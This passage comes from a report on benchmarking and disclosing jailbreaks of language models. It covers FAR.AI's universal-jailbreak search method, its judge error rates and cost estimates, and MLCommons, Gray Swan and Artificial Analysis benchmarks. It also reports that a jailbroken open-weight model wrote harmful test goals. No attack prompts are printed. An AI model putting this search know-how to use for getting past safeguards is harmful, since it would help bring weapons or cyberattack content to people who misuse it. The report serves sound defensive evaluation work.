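- **Narrower agreements:** researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers.
- **Published severity rules:** an outside expert could check a grade, ideally with a right of appeal.
- **Permanent reporting routes:** programmes would run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
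- **Sharing between companies:** developers would regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and defences.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics such as how long each problem took to fix. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has played this role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process.

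Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. The disagreement matters because a fixed deadline makes sense only if the jailbreak can be fixed in that time. A deadline also requires a definition of "fixed", since a filter may block the reported prompt and miss a close variant. A tester could generate new variants and require their success rate to fall below an agreed level.

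Companies also worry that researchers will publish too early. The proposal would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but a general description can be enough for a skilled attacker, as Timm and colleagues showed by building working attacks from public ideas. Legal liability is another reason for companies to resist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence, and a clearinghouse would create such records. Its collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves. It would also depend on the companies it grades, since they would fund the bounties and help write the severity rules.

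Testers who breach a provider's terms face legal risks, because the promises that protect good-faith security researchers may not cover them if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. None of the four proposed changes includes a promise by companies not to sue testers or close their accounts. Until companies make such promises, anyone running a benchmark will have to get written permission from each provider or accept that risk.

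Disclosure can also interfere with a comparison between models. If a tester reports a jailbreak to one company while tests of other models are still running, the information may be shared and lead to patches on some targets but not others. The tester can avoid this by finishing every campaign before sending any reports, but a severe jailbreak should not wait for weeks. In that case, the tester can replay it on all the remaining targets the same day, save the replies, and then report it.

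## Public benchmarks and formal standards

A public jailbreak benchmark standardizes details that researchers would otherwise choose for each study, such as the requests and the judge. Two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, appeared in early 2024. HarmBench provided a list of harmful requests, code for many attacks and a trained classifier to judge the replies. JailbreakBench added a set of harmless requests for comparison, a leaderboard and a public collection of attack prompts.

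A shared test helps only if people use it. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran HarmBench and four other safety tests on 24 models because they found safety evaluations still largely unstandardised. They cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

The requests in both 2024 benchmarks are public, so developers can train on them. Newer benchmarks keep more of their material private. Some also test commercial services with their filters on, estimate what a jailbreak costs, or check how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse.

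### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, comes closest to a standard test of deployed models. Timm and colleagues sent the same attacks to leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through each company's API, so the test included the companies' filters. The leaderboard's random search found the 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned earlier, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

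The attacks combine 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The others are 21 additions, 17 ways to transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. Each variant has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. A program assembled 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500. A different expert might have found far more or far fewer universal jailbreaks.

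The test has 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and the rest openly state a harmful purpose. A jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote most of the goals, and two outside experts rated each technical one. The experts agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have legitimate uses. As a further check, Timm and colleagues asked the four models whether each request was harmful. With one exception, the models either labelled the request harmful or refused to rate it.

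Running every variant on every goal would have taken more than two million attempts for four models. The team instead used a three-stage filter, which it applied separately to each combination of variant, model and domain:

| Stage | Goals per domain | Success rate needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75%, which makes the variant a universal jailbreak |

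The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and removes most of the weak variants. It rarely discards a good variant, because one that succeeds on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing on more than half of the first eight. The final stage is only partly independent of the first two, because 32 of its 72 goals had already been used to select the variants.

### How often the judges are wrong

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attempt succeeds only if the reply scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for harmful content.

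Timm and colleagues made a checklist of expected content for each request by collecting ten replies from the jailbroken DeepSeek model and extracting the key points. If DeepSeek got something wrong, this checklist could reward the same mistake and penalise a correct answer. The judges don't check the facts, so a convincing but useless answer could also count as a success.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies to test the judges. The judges agreed with the final labels on 89% of the replies. They wrongly accepted 8 of 354 failures, a false positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 successes, a false negative rate of 23.6%. The two rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before the team reviewed the 84 replies on which the labellers and judges had disagreed. The reviewers did not know which verdicts came from the labellers and which from the judges, but rechecking only the disagreements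 can only make the judges look better, because any mistakes the judges shared with the labellers remain uncorrected.

The missed successes make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. With these average error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 85% of goals would score only about 65%. To reach a measured 75%, it would have to work on

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 98% of goals

The real threshold is probably lower for strong jailbreaks, because their replies may be easier to recognise than the average successful reply in the sample. But the counts of 63 and 18 are more likely too low than too high.

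The judges missed successes most often in biology, where they missed 20 of 60. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average and would usually fail the final stage. This could help explain why neither search found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. It can't be the whole explanation, since the expert's variants produced ten such jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3.

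The judges' miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The human-labelled sample had 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The labellers first marked as successes five GPT-5.5 replies that the judges had marked as failures, but the second review reclassified all five as failures. That left no confirmed successes from either model, so the miss rate can't be calculated. A few dozen successful replies from a strong model, perhaps collected with its filters switched off, would make it possible to estimate the rate.

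### What the dollar figures mean

Each headline cost is the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each works out to about $3,650 in total spending. The total for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 jailbreaks, works out to about $5,000.

These averages reflect the providers' prices as well as the strength of their safeguards. If a company doubled its API prices, the cost of a jailbreak would double and the company could rise in the ranking, although its model would be no safer. Measuring the number of attempts per jailbreak would avoid this problem.

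An average also says little about an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, especially if most of the successful variants are near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate a second cost. They imagine an attacker who tries variants in random order, screens each on eight requests, and runs the survivors on many more until one proves universal. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

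cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the screen, N is the number of variants, and W is the expected number of variants that pass both the screen and the final check. The final check uses 103 requests because that is roughly enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

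R corrects for near-copies. The similarity of two variants is the number of techniques they share divided by the number used by either, excluding techniques that every variant uses. If one variant uses techniques 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four, so their similarity is 0.5. If these were the only two successes, they would count as 1.33 distinct jailbreaks, and R would be 2 / 1.33 = 1.5. Ten identical successes would give an R of 10.

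Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 variants pass the screen, W is 20 and R is 1.5. Testing one variant takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs 87.5 cents. The correction raises the number of variants the attacker expects to test from 50 to 75, so the estimated cost is about $66.

Excluding biology, a universal jailbreak by this measure costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the order of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains, at $206.

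If a search finds no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3. They use the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, by which the success rate is probably below 0.3% if 1,000 random variants contain no success. This gives the lower bound of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI says with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong because the formula calculates the average cost, not the minimum. If 0.3% of variants were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, at about a third of the average cost. The bound also assumes that the attacker draws variants at random from this one collection.

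The bound's value is doubtful as well. It is $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, and it stays the same if the attacker skips the screen and runs every variant on all 103 requests. The formula should give different values, since the price and the number of attempts both change. The $14,200 figure is safer to treat as a common label for "none found" than as a measured cost for any particular model.

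### What the leaderboard leaves out

The leaderboard separates weak safeguards from strong ones but can't rank the two strongest models, since both scored zero. It also leaves out adaptive searches, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stop improving against robust targets. FAR.AI's announcement says the team held back some attacks. AISI's experts, who had more access, did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

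The models also ran at different reasoning levels. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 used a high one. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference probably put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage and is unlikely to explain why they came out ahead.

A 75% threshold turns a continuous measure into a yes or no. A variant that works on 74% of goals is not counted, even though an attacker would find it nearly as useful as one that works on 76%. A developer could also reduce the count to zero by lowering every universal jailbreak's success rate to 70%. Publishing the full distribution of success rates would show whether many variants fall just below the threshold.

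The results depend heavily on the services' filters. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. The judges passed at least one reply to 15 of the requests on Grok 4.5, one on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and none on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's service blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 wrote anything. Google's service blocked nearly all the biological requests this way but almost none of the others. Such blocking may be the main reason that random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the models, including the two weak ones.

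The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how this protection affects ordinary users. A service that blocked every biology question would get a perfect score in that domain.

### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has one that measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) presents a draft, version 0.5. The benchmark reuses requests from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark, and its main measure is the resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0, in which the average gap was about 7.6 percentage points.

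The gap has an advantage when the judge is imperfect. If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without an attack, then

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates for unsafe replies. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a true gap of 10 points becomes 8. The judge's errors shrink the gap but can't create one. This protection disappears if the attack changes the error rates, for instance by making the model write nonsense that the judge mistakes for harmful text.

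The gap between a model's safe rates with and without attacks doesn't show how safe the model is in either condition. If attacks lower one model's safe rate from 99% to 90% and another's from 80% to 71%, both have a gap of 9 points, but the second gives unsafe replies almost three times as often under attack. MLCommons therefore reports the gap along with grades for the plain and attacked conditions, on a five-level scale from poor to excellent.

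The draft benchmark also covers models that read images, though with fewer attacks and kinds of harm. Its text tests use single messages in English. The consortium tuned the judge of the underlying safety benchmark to avoid marking unsafe replies as safe, and the draft uses a modified part of that judge. This suits developers looking for problems, but it tends to raise the measured number of unsafe replies. FAR.AI's judges tend to err in the opposite direction, so the two benchmarks would probably produce different rates for the same replies.

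### Two trackers launched in December 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for new models soon after their release. The company, which sells AI security services, has tested 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It uses single messages and longer conversations, and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. On the chemical test, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

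Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests, in which people adapt their attacks to each target. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prize money and focuses on AI agents. According to the contest statistics on the tracker, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and only about a quarter of those people ever succeeded. A success rate from such a contest therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

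The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The contest statistics count every message a participant sends. If an attack succeeds on the tenth message, its success rate is 10% by that count, but 100% in a benchmark that counts whole conversations. A fuzzer that sends single prompts avoids this ambiguity, but its results are hard to compare with those of a contest.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Outsiders can't inspect the test items for bias, so they have to rely on the conflict-of-interest policy.

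Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for business customers, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, the index includes harmless requests. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Four of its five parts adapt existing public tests, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. One of the public tests, *FORTRESS* (2025), uses attack prompts written by human experts and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects.

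A combined score can hide differences between models. Suppose a benchmark gave refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 65% of harmless ones would score 85, and so would a model with 85% on both. Buyers need to see both rates because the first model suits a public chatbot better, while the second may suit a chemistry company.

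Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters. This setup reflects what a determined attacker would face, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. The open-weight results are a poor guide for a company that plans to run such a model behind its own filter.

The table compares the main features of the four benchmarks:

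| | FAR.AI | MLCommons 1.0 | Gray Swan, chemical and biological tests | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Seven closed models from four companies | Eight open-weight models, without individual results | 54 models | 56 models, closed and open-weight |
| Goals | 360, on weapons and cyberattacks | 264 | Private | Four adapted public tests and one of its own |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations | Known techniques, undisclosed | Single messages and conversations | Expert-written prompts and common techniques |
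| Main measure | Universal jailbreaks and cost of finding one | Resilience gap | Chance of success per attempt | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones |
| Openness | Redacted report, with full version on request | Design and judge error rates | Results and data, but no test items | Results, with four parts based on public tests |

The judges and budgets differ too. FAR.AI requires three scores from one model and tries each surviving variant on up to 72 goals per domain. MLCommons validated its judges on 859 human-labelled replies, and the eleven attacks in its results apply the same techniques to every target. None of the four lets a fuzzer adapt to the target within a fixed number of queries.

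### Do the rankings agree?

The overlap between these benchmarks is too small for a firm answer. MLCommons has not published results for named models, so nobody can compare its ranking with the others. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's. But FAR.AI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the Gray Swan figures above are for models released four months later.

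Even a full comparison of FAR.AI's four models would be weak evidence, because a benchmark that ranked them at random would match FAR.AI's leaderboard one time in twelve. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those rankings fit the leaderboard because two models tied for first place. Comparing ten or more shared models would be a better test.

The two benchmarks' results appear to conflict on which kind of misuse is harder to prevent. FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks for two current models but no biological ones. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks on each of the three models above succeeded slightly more often for biology than for chemistry. The success rates for biology were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

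Several differences could explain this. A model can still give harmful help occasionally even if no attack works on 75% of requests. Gray Swan also uses conversations with several messages, and FAR.AI's judges missed a third of the biological successes. The biological goals may also be easier in one benchmark than in the other.

Results from other testers also suggest that FAR.AI's zero for biology reflects its method. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. No model resisted completely. Cisco counted successes on individual queries, so its figure does not contradict FAR.AI's finding that no single attack worked on most requests.

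The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, used a still lower threshold. It needed only one workable attack plan per chatbot, whereas FAR.AI looked for attacks that work on most requests. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the office tested the four chatbots covertly in spring 2026 and got a plan from each in under 12 hours. The GAO's summary does not match individual results to named chatbots, so readers can't use it to rank them.

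A model's rank also depends on the type of attack. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, even though Gemini 4 Neon had higher rates for chemical and biological misuse. A company choosing a model to read untrusted web pages could therefore reasonably prefer one that ranks poorly on jailbreaks.

### Formal standards

Formal standards mostly cover how an organisation manages AI risks, leaving most of the design of a fuzzing campaign to the tester. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, requires an organisation to set objectives, assess and treat risks, monitor results, audit itself and correct problems, but it does not name a jailbreak benchmark or set a pass mark. A company could comply whether it tested its model with a few old prompts or a large adaptive search, as long as it could justify the choice to an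 auditor.

The MLCommons draft shows how a benchmark could fill in some of these details. It suggests that a company set a maximum resilience gap for each kind of harm before releasing a model, and test again whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears. The company would keep these records for auditors:

- **Benchmark version:** the random-number seeds, judge settings and scoring rules.
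- **Test log:** hashed records of the prompts, replies, times, model version and attack settings.
- **Results:** the safe rates and resilience gap for each kind of harm.
- **Decisions:** the risks identified, the safeguards chosen and the reasons for choosing them.

This would be enough to check a fixed set of attacks. To reconstruct a fuzzing campaign, an auditor would also need to know which seed and mutation produced each prompt, what verdicts the steering judge returned, how many calls went to helper models and why the search stopped.

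ISO and IEC are also updating their standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989. The planned text, quoted in the MLCommons draft, treats a jailbreak as a prompt injection that comes from the user. It also states that "jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely", though developers can reduce their frequency and harm. If so, a test standard can't sensibly require zero jailbreaks under an unlimited search, and any pass mark has to specify a search budget. A separate project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, covers red teaming.

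AI 800-1, a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out objectives and practices for managing the risk that powerful AI models will be misused. One appendix describes the key characteristics of measurement tasks, and two others apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. Another NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, but a fuzzer's later prompts depend on the target's earlier replies, so guidance written for ordinary benchmarks needs additions to cover fuzzers.

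NIST also helps to develop tests. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI produced under a research agreement with NIST's AI centre. Government experts helped choose its scope and question types. It tests whether models help with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses, and whether they recognise the danger. The benchmark could improve the choice of goals for a fuzzer, particularly in chemistry, where FAR.AI's reviewers struggled to agree on what was harmful.

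OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is a more practical guide for security testers. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The manual divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers AI agents and whole applications as well as models, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

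A fuzzing campaign would fall mainly in the exploitation phase. Two teams could follow all eight phases in order and still choose different query budgets, judges and rules for counting successes. "Reproducible" also needs a numerical definition, since a real jailbreak may work only some of the time.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is narrower than any of these documents and closer to a pass mark. It requires that no "known or readily discoverable instance" of its listed jailbreak types can reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could adopt it as a condition for buying AI systems. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard would not make a model secure, because it covers only fixed attacks built from known techniques.

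The words "readily discoverable" are also open to dispute. A search of 1,000 random combinations would probably miss a jailbreak that turns up once in 5,000, but a search of 20,000 would almost certainly find it. A developer could therefore pass the smaller test and fail the larger one with the same model. The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale, which Ferreira describes, would not settle the matter because it grades jailbreaks that someone has already found.
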